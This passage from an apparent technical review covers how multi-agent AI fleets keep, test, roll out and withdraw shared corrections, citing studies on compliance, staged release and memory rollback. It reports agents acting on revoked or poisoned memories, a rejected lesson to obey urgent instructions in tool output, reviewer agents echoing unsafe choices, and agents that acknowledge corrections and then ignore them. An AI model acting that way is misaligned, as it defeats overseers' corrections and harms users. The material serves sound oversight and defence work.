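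With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth rewrite has no strong parent, so the system labels it trusted and the harmful action goes ahead. A threshold of 0.1 would keep the warning through all five rewrites. The researchers chose these weights, so the test shows how the labelling rule behaves rather than how well a model can recognise its own paraphrases.

The trace also fails if an agent leaves out a memory's parent and the software has no recent retrieval to infer it from. A stricter setting blocks any sensitive action that rests on a memory without parents. In the tests, it stopped this attack but also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had given directly. Most human corrections also begin as direct instructions, so a fleet using this setting should record the overseer's message as a trusted parent.

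None of this shows that a rule is right. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for checking whether shared memories are still valid, gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains authentic after someone cancels the booking. Likewise, an overseer who misunderstands a policy can sign the wrong rule with a valid key. MemLineage would label that rule trusted and let the fleet take all 840 wrong actions in the earlier example.

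A link in the graph also doesn't mean that the earlier entry justified the later one. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a false memory can cause an action while providing no support for it. None of the benchmarks they catalogue tests the whole chain from source to action, and few systems are reported to protect their logs against tampering.

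### Measurements from a working memory service

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tests MemClaw, a commercial memory service, in live operation. The group that built MemClaw also designed the tests, and it acknowledges that this is not an independent audit. It didn't compare MemClaw with other services. The main measurements date from 30 May 2026:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
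| Scope: do searches hide restricted memories? | 72 of 164 searches that should have found nothing returned the memory |
| Supersession: does a new fact replace the old one? | Yes in all 90 cases where the service stored both |
| Provenance: can software follow a chain of four entries to its start? | Yes for all 50 chains, with the right writer at every step |
| Propagation: do the right agents find a new fact? | 117 of 120 searches within the fleet found it, and none of 80 from other fleets did |

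In another scope failure the paper reports, an agent with access only to its own fleet's memories could open another fleet's memory if it had that memory's identifier. The service had the requesting agent's identity but did not use it. After the company fixed this, all 36 such attempts failed. The fix did not apply to searches, which used an organisation-wide key and a fleet filter.

MemClaw may reject a correction as a duplicate and keep the outdated fact, a serious problem that the supersession result hides. It checks whether a new entry closely resembles an existing one, and rejects it if so, before it checks for contradictions. A correction from "The service runs in region A" to "The service runs in region B" could therefore be rejected. MemClaw rejected 206 of 400 entries in this test. The repetitive wording of the test entries caused some of the rejections, but the researchers could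 not tell how many. An operator can check for this problem by submitting a correction that changes only one word of a stored rule and seeing which version the agents receive.

The perfect provenance score shows only that MemClaw preserves the links it receives, because the test software supplied the parent of each entry. The test did not measure whether MemClaw can discover missing links. In earlier runs, some chains broke because the test wrote entries faster than the service's limit of ten a second and the service rejected the excess. A busy fleet could lose parts of its record in the same way unless its software retries the rejected entries.

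### Letting agents check the source

A good record can also help agents while they work. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make fewer mistakes when they can check where a lesson came from. Their system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary and the full log of the task that produced it. It prompts the agent to consult them when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt.

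The researchers compared this with giving the agent the same lessons and no sources. They used eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments and customer service. They also measured how often an agent failed tasks that it usually solved without memory:

| What the agent had | Average score | Failures on tasks it usually solved |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% when run again |
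| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons with their sources | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The 9.7% shows how much results vary between runs even without a memory, so the clearest comparison is between the two versions with lessons. The version with access to sources had about a third fewer of these failures. A model that judged the causes attributed 26 failures to wrong or misapplied lessons when the agent had only the lessons, and 13 when it also had the sources. The instruction to check may have contributed to the difference, because only the agents with sources received it.

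In the three simulated text worlds, agents opened the sources in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. In a household example, another memory system produced the lesson that a task was finished once an object was beside a lit lamp. The log of the original task contradicted this, so an agent with access to the log could have caught the error.

These lessons came from agents' own attempts, not from human corrections. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that keeping the overseer's words would help agents notice when a rule has drifted from what the person said. But if the overseer was mistaken, those words would contain the same mistake, and checking the rule against them would make it look well supported.

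### Record-keeping in research and law

Researchers have paid more attention to recording the history of an agent's memories than to using those records. Of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 153 deal with provenance, but only 88 deal with auditing how an agent used its memory and 72 with who authorised a stored item to influence the agent's actions. The survey does not cover the whole field, but its searches deliberately looked for work on governance, so it probably does not understate the interest in these topics.

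Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Most code-review fleets would fall outside these rules.

Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. An agent that writes new rules from records of work done under a biased rule could create such a loop. The Act does not specify whether a memory of text rules counts as continued learning. Since such a memory changes how a system behaves during use, an operator of a hiring agent would be prudent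 to assume that it counts.

The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for those built into products that other EU safety laws cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Operators should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to them.

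Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for a shared correction memory. If a rule stays in use for a year, the organisation could delete the log of how it arose while agents are still following it. The record should last at least as long as the rule and anything agents have written based on it.

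## Testing a rule before every agent receives it

Even a complete record of where a rule came from doesn't show how agents will behave once they have it. An operator can find out by first trying the rule on a limited number of tasks. The trial should test whether agents follow the rule and whether it makes them fail at other work, and it needs enough tasks to separate the rule's effect from chance.

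### Whether agents follow the rule

The hypothetical fleet follows a wrong rule in 70% of matching tasks. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured compliance with real corrections. They went through about two months of one user's work with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent had done something the user corrected. From these they prepared 19 test tasks with 29 checks, each on a preference such as removing temporary files before finishing. The tasks did not mention the preferences, and the researchers built the agents' memories only from the other cases. The results are averages over six models:

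| How the agent received the preferences | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions, plus checks during the work | 70.1% |

Choosing the relevant rules did not help, so finding the right one among 29 was not the agents' difficulty. They often acknowledged a correction, or repeated the rule in their plan, and then finished the task without following it. Sometimes they treated the preference as less important than completing the task.

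The first row gives the baseline for measuring a rule's effect. At these rates, agents in the hypothetical fleet would do the right thing in about 76 of the 240 matching tasks a day with no rule, 132 with all the rules in the prompt and 168 with checks. An operator who measured compliance only after adding the rule might credit it with all 132, when it had raised the number by only about 56.

If the correction is a safety fix, such as a ban on copying customer data to test servers, agents with the rule in their prompts would still break it in 108 tasks a day. The real number could be lower, because the test covers habits that had repeatedly annoyed one user, and models may follow a serious prohibition more reliably. Still, an operator should not assume a hazard is fixed just because the rule is in memory, and should use software to block the action where possible.

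### Building a check that works

TellOnce, the system behind the last row of the table, prepares a check for each rule where it can:

1. A language model decides how to check the rule. Ordinary code can enforce a word limit, a required field or an exact value. Most other rules need a language model as the checker, with a description of when the rule applies and what counts as breaking it.
2. The model writes three to nine examples, including cases that follow the rule, cases that break it and cases to which it does not apply.
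3. A second model call receives the rule, the proposed check and the examples without their expected answers. It judges whether the check preserves the rule's meaning and labels the examples itself.
4. If the labels agree, the software runs the check on every example. It activates the check only if all the results are right.

The model can revise a failed check up to three times. If the check still fails, the rule stays in the prompt as guidance without a check. If the rule's meaning is unclear, it is not used.

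In one example, a user asks the agent to preserve comments that explain why a workaround is needed. A file contains code that retries a connection because an old proxy closes idle connections, and a comment explains this. If the agent keeps the code but deletes the explanation, the check fails and the software can return the work for revision. If the agent rewords the explanation, the check passes. If the software has no copy of the original comment, the result is "unknown", which does not count as compliance.

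Many rules cannot have such a check. Zhou and colleagues tried the process on 31 rules and correctly got no check for the 19 that were impossible to judge reliably from what the software could observe. For the other 12, the process produced 8 checks that passed all their examples. A person would have to inspect a sample of the agents' work for rules without a working check.

The benefit also varies between models. In a larger test, simulated users corrected agents during practice tasks, and the researchers then froze the memories and gave the agents new tasks. The table shows how often an answer broke at least one applicable preference on ClawArena, a benchmark in which information changes as the agent works:

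| Model | No memory | Relevant rules as text | Rules with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |

In a fleet that used both Luna and Haiku, a correction could change the behavior of one group of agents and have almost no effect on the other.

Compliance can also fall as the memory grows. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged the rule library from 47 to 497 rules, the share of relevant rules that TellOnce selected for a task fell from 93.3% to 80.0%. An operator should test a new rule alongside everything else in the memory, and retest important rules as the memory grows.

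### Giving the agent the rule at the right moment

Vahdat and Vaezipoor, whose method for resolving conflicts between overseers appeared earlier, tested compliance on their own benchmark, DC-Bench, which has 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support. In each, the agent receives a correction while working on one company and must apply it to another. The agent complied 10% of the time without memory, 55% with plain retrieval from old transcripts, and 95% with their full system, Decision Context.

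Decision Context rewrites each correction as a rule, worded as a direct instruction. It then looks for the step in the original session where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. When a later agent reaches a similar step, it adds the rule before the agent's next action. It adds formatting rules at the start instead, because a search based on a question about a company's revenue is unlikely to find a rule about currency symbols.

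The improvement over plain retrieval came from several changes made together, so the results do not show how much the timing contributed. The same team built the benchmark, the competing versions and the scoring criteria. But the result held across all six models they tried, with average compliance between 93% and 97%.

Decision Context scored 100% in 65 of the 71 scenarios and zero in two, a difference its average doesn't show. An operator with a similar system could have high average compliance even if agents never follow one important rule, so each important rule needs its own test.

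Vahdat and Vaezipoor also tried adding a one-sentence reason to each rule. Compliance stayed the same or fell slightly on every model they tested, because the agent sometimes weighed the reason and overrode the rule. The reason is still worth recording for the people who edit and review the memory, but an operator should test whether agents do better with it in the prompt. That test needs to measure more than compliance, since an agent is right to override a rule when it doesn't fit the situation.

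### Whether the rule causes failures elsewhere

A rule that agents follow reliably does more damage if it is too broad. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, describe a test for this, which they call *falsification-gated*. A language model writes each lesson with a condition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a way to check the result. The software then adds the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's performance with and without it on 40 tasks:

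| Tasks | Purpose | Requirement for storing the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 8 similar tasks | To see whether the lesson helps beyond the original case | The average score rises by at least 3 percentage points |
| 16 boundary tasks | To see whether the agent applies the lesson where it shouldn't | No more than 5% fail |
| 16 older tasks that the agent already completes | To see whether the lesson damages existing abilities | The average loss is no more than 1 point |

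One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a single failed boundary task is enough to keep a lesson out.

In one case, an agent had learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This raised its score on similar tasks by 10.4 points. But the agent also edited the event when the user wanted to add a second one, cancel the existing one, or change only a reminder, and it failed 3 of the 16 boundary tasks. The software narrowed the condition to requests that explicitly ask to change an event's time and match exactly one event. The gain fell to 7.6 points, but the agent no longer failed any boundary tasks, and the lesson passed.

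The system allows one such repair per lesson. It rejected a lesson that told agents to act directly on urgent instructions in a tool's output, although that lesson also improved performance on similar tasks. The lesson failed 5 of the 16 boundary tasks, which included planted instructions, and no narrower condition would have separated its good uses from its bad ones.

In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected 101 others that had passed the test on similar tasks. These 101 failed 23% of their boundary tasks on average, compared with 1% for the stored lessons. An organisation that tested lessons only on similar tasks would have stored all 101.

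Tang and colleagues then removed parts of the method and measured how many of the stored lessons made the agent worse on separate tasks:

| Version | Stored lessons that did harm |
|---|---|
| Full method | 3.6% |
| No older tasks | 8.1% |
| A language model's judgement instead of checks on the actual outcome | 9.4% |
| No boundary tasks | 10.6% |
| Lessons as free text, without separate fields | 11.3% |

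Removing the boundary tasks also lowered the agent's success rate on a set of web tasks from 39.8% to 37.4%, so the stricter test did not make the agent less capable. With about eight boundary tasks per lesson, tasks chosen to expose a particular lesson caught roughly twice as many harmful lessons as tasks picked at random.

The table also suggests that the method works best when software can check the outcome, for example by inspecting a database or running a program's tests. This is its main practical limit, because many human corrections concern tone, judgement or policy and have no such check. Someone other than the overseer who gave the correction should then decide the right answer for each test task. An overseer who misunderstands a policy would mark the wrong answers as right, and the rule would pass.

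Sixteen tasks is also a small sample, since a lesson that fails in 10% of boundary situations still has about a 19% chance of passing all of them. For a rule that removes a check, an operator would want many more tasks. But even the basic test takes 80 runs per lesson, 40 with it and 40 without. At 40 corrections a day, that is 3,200 runs, more than half of what the hypothetical fleet does in a day, so it makes sense to reserve the full test for rules that would reach many agents or affect serious actions.

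The test tasks should include some unrelated to the rule, because a rule in every agent's prompt could cause errors on work it was never meant for. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) gave agents *skills*, which are written procedures longer than a typical rule. A short description of each skill stays in the prompt, and the agent opens the full text when it decides to use the skill. Agents answered 81 questions about US Treasury documents correctly without skills but incorrectly with them. In 14 of these cases, the agents had not opened any skill, and Tank and Nama attribute the change to the descriptions alone. They ran each version only once, so some of the 14 may be due to chance.

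### A separate test for each model

The right number of rules also depends on the model. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* reports how several models did on tasks with everyday apps when IBM gave them none, some or all of the rules they had written from their own experience:

| Model | No rules | Some rules | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 85.7% with 47 | 89.3% with 191 |
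| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 55.4% with about 29 | 51.2% with 199 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | Not reported | 87.5% with 72 |

More rules helped DeepSeek. But the weaker gpt-oss did better with a few rules selected for each task than with all of them, and GLM-5 did not improve with its full set.

The difference between 55.4% and 51.2% is about seven tasks, only a little above IBM's noise level. IBM also compared the options on the same tasks it used to report the results, which slightly inflates the best option's score. Because each model wrote its own rules, the scores in the table depend on how well a model writes rules as well as how well it uses them. IBM did not test giving every model the same rules, as a fleet with one shared memory would.

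An operator whose fleet runs different models cannot assume that a test result from one model holds for another. IBM warns that a weak model given too many rules performs worse without producing an error message. The operator should therefore run the tests on each model in the fleet, and again before changing models. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a large customer-support system that keeps a separate baseline for each model and reruns its full evaluation before any switch.

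### How much results change by chance

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed. When IBM's engineers ran an identical DeepSeek configuration more than once, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome, some in each direction, while the total barely moved. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* bases its five-task noise level on these runs. IBM at first counted a lead of 1.2 percentage points over a rival memory system as a win, but now calls it a tie.

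Other work found the same problem. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one version of an agent beat another by 0.3 points on a task scored from 0 to 1, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested many configurations on four tasks. In 42% of the configuration-task pairs, the agent finished the task in some runs but not in others.

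This noise makes it hard to tell which failures a rule caused. Across all their tests, Tank and Nama counted 553 tasks that agents completed only with skills and 324 that they completed only without them. Outcomes therefore changed in 20% of the 4,374 comparisons, close to the 19% IBM saw when it changed nothing. The models and tasks differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but many of the 324 failures could have occurred by chance. Chance alone should produce about as many failures as fixes, so the surplus of 229 fixes is better evidence that the skills helped overall.

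Repeating the runs helps to separate failures caused by an edit from random ones. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) checked 27 skill edits that had passed the paper's acceptance test. None consistently broke a task, but after each of eight edits, the agent failed at least one trial of a task it had been completing reliably. A team that ran each task once might have blamed those edits for random failures.

Detecting small effects requires many repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each version of the agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

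### How many tasks a trial needs

An operator can calculate the size of a trial in advance. Suppose agents fail 2% of the tasks that match a rule, and the operator wants to know whether the rule raises this to 5%. Half of the matching tasks go to agents with the rule and half to agents without it. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rule does nothing, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, the usual approximation is

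> tasks per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. For rates of 2% and 5%, the formula gives 585 and a slightly more exact version gives 588, so the trial needs about 590 matching tasks in each group.

In the hypothetical fleet, 4% of tasks match the rule. If ten agents receive it and each does 30 tasks a day, they do 300 tasks, of which only 12 match. Reaching 590 takes about 49 days. The answer depends heavily on how bad the rule is:

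| Failure rate with the rule, up from 2% | Matching tasks per group | Days for ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,830 | 319 |
| 5% | 590 | 49 |
| 10% | 140 | 12 |
| 30% | 26 | 2 |

A trial with ten agents can thus reveal a disastrous rule within days, but not a moderately harmful one.

The operator can shorten the trial by comparing the ten agents with all 190 others. The larger comparison group gives a more precise estimate of the normal failure rate, so the ten agents need only about 250 matching tasks, or three weeks. Choosing agents whose work often matches the rule saves even more time. If 40% of their tasks match, ten agents complete 590 matching tasks in five days, but the comparison group must be doing the same kind of work.

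Tracking the failure rate across all tasks would take much longer. If only 4% of tasks match, a rise from 2% to 5% in their failure rate raises the overall rate from 2% to 2.12%. Detecting that increase would take about 220,000 tasks per group, or two years for the ten agents, so a dashboard of overall errors could look normal throughout a trial of a harmful rule.

### Replaying old tasks first

Few organisations will wait 49 days to adopt a correction, since the other agents would meanwhile work without a fix that is probably right. Starting with tasks the fleet has already done is faster. The hypothetical fleet logs 240 matching tasks a day, so two and a half days of logs supply 590. An agent can do each task twice in a test environment, once with the rule and once without. That takes 1,180 runs, about a fifth of the fleet's daily work.

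Running the same tasks with and without the rule also makes the comparison more efficient, because the operator can ignore every task that has the same result both times. Suppose 30 of the 590 tasks succeed only without the rule and 12 succeed only with it. If the rule made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This calculation is the *McNemar test*, which Tank and Nama also used. If agents were perfectly consistent apart from the effect of the rule, about 260 tasks would be enough. The more their results vary by chance, the closer the number of tasks needed comes to 590.

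Anyone who rewords the rule after seeing these results needs new tasks for the next test, because the new wording may fit only the old tasks. Lonkar (2026) requires this in the procedure proposed in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. Lonkar also recommends comparing the agent's important abilities with those of a fixed earlier version instead of the latest one. In Tang and colleagues' method, each new lesson may lower the score on older tasks by up to 1 point relative to the current agent, so twenty lessons could each pass and together lower it by almost 20 points. Lonkar's procedure has statistical guarantees under stated assumptions but has not yet been tested on real agents.

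Replay should therefore come before a staged release, but it cannot replace one. It misses several kinds of problem:

- A log records how a website or customer responded to what the first agent did. If the rule leads to a different action, someone has to simulate the response, and the simulation may be wrong.
- If the operator selects old tasks by the rule's written condition, the test leaves out tasks where agents apply the rule by mistake. The selection needs look-alike and unrelated tasks too.
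- Old tasks cannot include next month's software, customers or policies.
- Rare disasters may not appear. If a rule causes a serious error once in 1,000 matching tasks, there is a 55% chance that 590 tasks contain none.

### Releasing the rule in stages

In a *staged release*, an operator gives a change to a few agents first and to the rest only if it does no harm. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a recommended sequence of replay, a closed test environment, a small live release, independent review and then wider release, with conditions for reversing the change. The customer-support system mentioned earlier first sends 1% to 5% of its traffic to a new version, which in a fleet of 200 would mean 2 to 10 agents. LinkedIn engineers tried new working methods on new, low-traffic tasks before extending them to busier ones, according to *Self-evolving Agentic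 Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026).

These companies release new versions of an agent in stages, while a shared correction memory may receive dozens of rules a day. CodeRabbit keeps a new learning within one pull request until that pull request merges. This resembles a first stage, but a single pull request provides far too little evidence to measure a failure rate.

After a good replay, the live stage can focus on what replay could not show. The operator should decide beforehand what will end the trial, such as any unauthorised payment or a set number of complaints, and have someone read a sample of the matching tasks. Testing for a significant difference every day and stopping at the first one raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%. That higher risk is acceptable if an alarm only delays a style rule, but an urgent safety fix should already be in force as a temporary restriction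 during the trial.

The ten agents also need separate storage for what they learn during the trial. If they write to the shared memory as usual, a lesson based on the new rule could reach the other 190 agents before the trial ends, and it would stay in the shared memory even if the operator then rejected the rule.

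## Withdrawing a wrong correction from every agent

Some wrong rules will pass every trial, and a rule that was right in June may be wrong by December. The operator then has to withdraw it from agents that may have used it for days. The work has six steps:

1. Stop the software from giving the rule to any agent.
2. Find copies of the rule and any memories that agents wrote under its influence.
3. List the tasks it may have affected.
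4. Repair or reverse what went wrong in those tasks.
5. Write a replacement, if agents need one.
6. Test whether the agents now behave differently.

The first step should take minutes, because each day of delay adds 168 wrong actions in the hypothetical fleet. The operator can take this step before anyone knows the right rule. The operator should hide the wrong rule rather than erase it, because the next two steps need its wording, identifier and history.

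### Revoked rules that agents still receive

Many memory systems keep an outdated entry and mark it as no longer valid. The mark protects agents only if something checks it when they search the memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, September 2026) tested whether five systems do this: Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and cognee. Each system held an old policy that permitted something harmful and a newer one that prohibited it. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. An agent then searched the memory with an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Nine models tried each scenario ten times.

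No system enforced the withdrawal in every case. When the old and new policies arrived as ordinary text, Mem0, LangMem and cognee never recorded that the old one had been revoked. Zep recorded this in six of the nine scenarios but did not show the record to the application, so the application could not filter out the old policy. Graphiti recorded it in four and showed the record, but its default search still returned revoked policies.

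To measure the harm, the researchers marked the old policies as revoked themselves. Graphiti still returned the old policy every time and ranked it first. Mem0 did the same, but only after the researchers switched off a filter that is on by default. Agents using these two set-ups chose the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The rate ranged from 15% to 60% across models, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer. The researchers then tried several remedies:

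| Remedy | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruct the agent to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Filter out revoked entries before the agent reads them | 0% |

The instruction helped little because the agent saw only the text of the two policies, with nothing to show which one was out of date.

The filter must cover every agent that reads the memory. In a further test on Graphiti, one agent acted, a second reviewed the decision by searching the same memory, and a third planned the next task. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer also chose it in 96.3% of cases. Filtering all three agents' searches eliminated unsafe choices. After withdrawing a rule, an operator should therefore search for it as each kind of agent would, including the reviewers.

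### Conversations already under way

A filter cannot remove a rule from the prompt of an agent that has already read it. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers built 144 conversations of 15 turns and put one error into the assistant's third reply. The error could then spread if the software saved it to memory or if the user asked a follow-up question that assumed it was true. To separate these two routes, the researchers ran each conversation four times, giving the memory software and the simulated user either the wrong reply or a corrected one. The memory route generally had the stronger and more lasting effect.

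They then repaired the memory, the conversation or both, and asked the assistant directly about the fact in later turns. The table shows how much more often it repeated the error than in a run that never contained it:

| What the researchers repaired | Extra errors, in percentage points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 | – |
| The conversation | 12.9 | 27.5% |
| The memory | 5.3 | 70.2% |
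| Both | 0.3 | 98.3% |

The repair test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the exact shares may not hold for current agents. It still suggests that the operator should fix the memory first, then restart any session that has already loaded the rule.

The error also faded from ordinary replies well before it left the memory. An operator who sees no trace of a bad rule in a few recent conversations could wrongly conclude that it is gone.

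### Copies and derived memories

Deleting a rule leaves behind every *derived memory*, an item that an agent wrote from the rule or under its influence. Records of past work can lead a model to write down the same mistake again, as an earlier section explained, and a single note can be enough. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, agents that chose the unsafe action saved that decision as an explicit note. Later agents searched the memory through the filter that had previously stopped every unsafe action, but they chose the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs because the note was a current entry and the filter did not remove it. The rate was 8% to 13% when Graphiti processed the decisions in its usual way, since it discarded most of them.

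Searching for the rule's wording will miss some copies. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a memory that updates itself by looking up the five entries most similar to each new one. Searches put the current fact first 95% of the time when new entries contained their subject's full name, but only 71% of the time when they used a short form, because the system often failed to find the old entry it should have replaced. An operator should therefore follow the recorded links from the rule to its descendants and search for abbreviations and former names.

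Withdrawing a correction also means updating any summaries that repeat it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studied a summary that still stated a restriction after a newer record had withdrawn it. The models often relied on the summary without checking its source.

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured how leaving derived memories in place affects agents' accuracy. They gave agents facts, some of them wrong, about fictional companies, and the agents saved conclusions drawn from those facts. When the researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, agents answered 90.7% of related questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%. The longer the researchers waited to correct a fact, the more conclusions the agents drew from it.

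Only about a quarter of the derived memories were wrong after a correction. For example, an agent might note that a release needs a manual check because it touches billing and because the service has a new name, when either reason would be enough. If the new name turns out to be a mistake, the release still needs the check because it touches billing.

A memory therefore doesn't need a link to everything an agent read. When a language model recorded only the items that supported each conclusion, its links led to about half of all the descendants in the longest chains of reasoning but to at least 95% of the wrong ones. The same number of links chosen at random led to about two thirds of the wrong ones. Being able to check fewer descendants depends on conclusions having more than one supporting reason. In a second test, where each fact led to the next with no alternative support, nearly every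 descendant of a changed fact was wrong. An operator who doesn't know which kind of memory the fleet has should check all the descendants. Chae and colleagues did not test memories that several agents share.

### From 30,000 tasks to 1,200

The hypothetical fleet does 30,000 tasks in five days. Without a record of which tasks received the rule, any of them could be affected. A retrieval log narrows the list to the 4% that matched the rule, or 1,200 tasks. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 100 hours instead of the 2,500 needed to review all 30,000.

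At 70% compliance, the agents followed the rule in about 840 of those 1,200 tasks. The operator can't tell from the log which ones, but can start by reviewing the tasks where a mistake could do the most harm. If 12 of the 240 matching tasks each day involve a payment, someone should check the 60 payments from those five days before any badly worded comments.

Peng and colleagues' StateWise offers a way to sort the rest. Before an agent acts, StateWise removes or changes one memory, leaves everything else the same and checks whether the agent proposes a different action. An operator could run the same test afterwards on logged tasks, though agents' results also vary by chance.

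Searching the log for the wrong correction misses tasks that retrieved only a memory derived from it, so the operator must also search for each derived memory. The log is also of little use for a rule pinned in every prompt, because it would list all 30,000 tasks. The operator would then have to select tasks by the rule's written conditions, and could miss those where agents misapplied it.

### Following the damage through a task

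Once the operator has found an affected task, much of the work in it may still be good. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose *dependency-guided rollback*, which tries to redo only the part that a faulty memory spoiled. Suppose a shopping agent's memory wrongly says that a customer prefers red running shoes, when the customer prefers black:

1. While the agent works, software records which memories and earlier steps each new step used.
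2. After someone identifies the faulty memory, the software follows these links forward to the search for red shoes and the recommendation. It does not suspect a step merely because it came later.
3. It keeps any linked step that also has support from a source the fault did not affect.
4. It deletes the faulty memory, sets aside derived memories that repeat its false details and have no other support, and marks the remaining affected steps as invalid.
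5. It repeats the invalid steps that the final answer needs, and writes a new answer.

The researchers tested this on 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support tasks, using GPT-4o. They counted how often each method produced a correct new answer, and how often the failure returned when a fresh agent used the repaired memory. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of lasting repairs:

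| Method | Correct new answer | Failure returned | Lasting repair | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| The same, but repeating most of the task | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

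Rollback was best at fixing the immediate answer, and it kept every sound memory. But failures recurred more often after rollback than after repairs planned by a language model, especially when the fault was an outdated memory. For a memory that 200 agents will keep using, repeating more of the task is probably worth the extra calls. On a harder set of 50 tasks, mostly with several faulty memories, rollback produced a correct answer in 68% of cases, compared with 54% for the next best method.

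The third step is lenient because it keeps a derived memory if even one of its sources is unaffected. For example, a plan that sets a destination and a budget is kept even if the unaffected source supports only the destination. Chae and colleagues point out that conclusions that need two facts therefore go unrepaired when only one of the facts was wrong. The benchmark also barely tests the clean-up of derived memories, since rollback found other support for 141 of the 143 it examined. All the methods started with the faulty memory already identified.

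### What an operator cannot undo

Rollback repairs only the agent's own records. It cannot unsend an email, recover a payment or change a decision that a manager made after reading a wrong report. An organisation can only compensate for these effects, for example by asking for the money back or sending a correction to everyone who received the report. Repeating a task can also repeat its side effects, so an agent that redoes a payment task may pay twice unless it runs in a test environment.

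Deleting the rule also does not change a model that the organisation has already trained on records of the affected tasks. As with any correction trained into the weights, the organisation has to restore an earlier model or retrain, and it can use the list of 1,200 tasks to identify which records to leave out.

### Removing a rule or replacing it

Removing a wrong rule makes agents safer but may leave them without information they need. Peng and colleagues ran the same 150 coding tasks with one memory record correct, corrupted, removed or repaired:

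| State of the record | Correct and safe outcomes | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Removal prevented most of the unsafe actions, but the agent still completed far fewer tasks than with a correct record. The repaired condition did better than the correct one, so StateWise must have helped in other ways too. It could inspect the workspace and ask a simulated developer questions. Dropping the final safety check on the action lowered the score by only 2.7 points.

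The repairs also lasted across tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the software reset the conversation and workspace between tasks and kept only the memory. After a repair in the first task, agents completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly, compared with 1.0% when the record stayed corrupted.

A replacement entry does not work reliably if the old entry stays beside it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), the older model Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when it was given the current fact and an unrelated one. When the obsolete version replaced the unrelated fact, Qwen2.5 answered only 33 correctly, although the prompt indicated which version was newer. Qwen3's accuracy fell from 100% to 88%.

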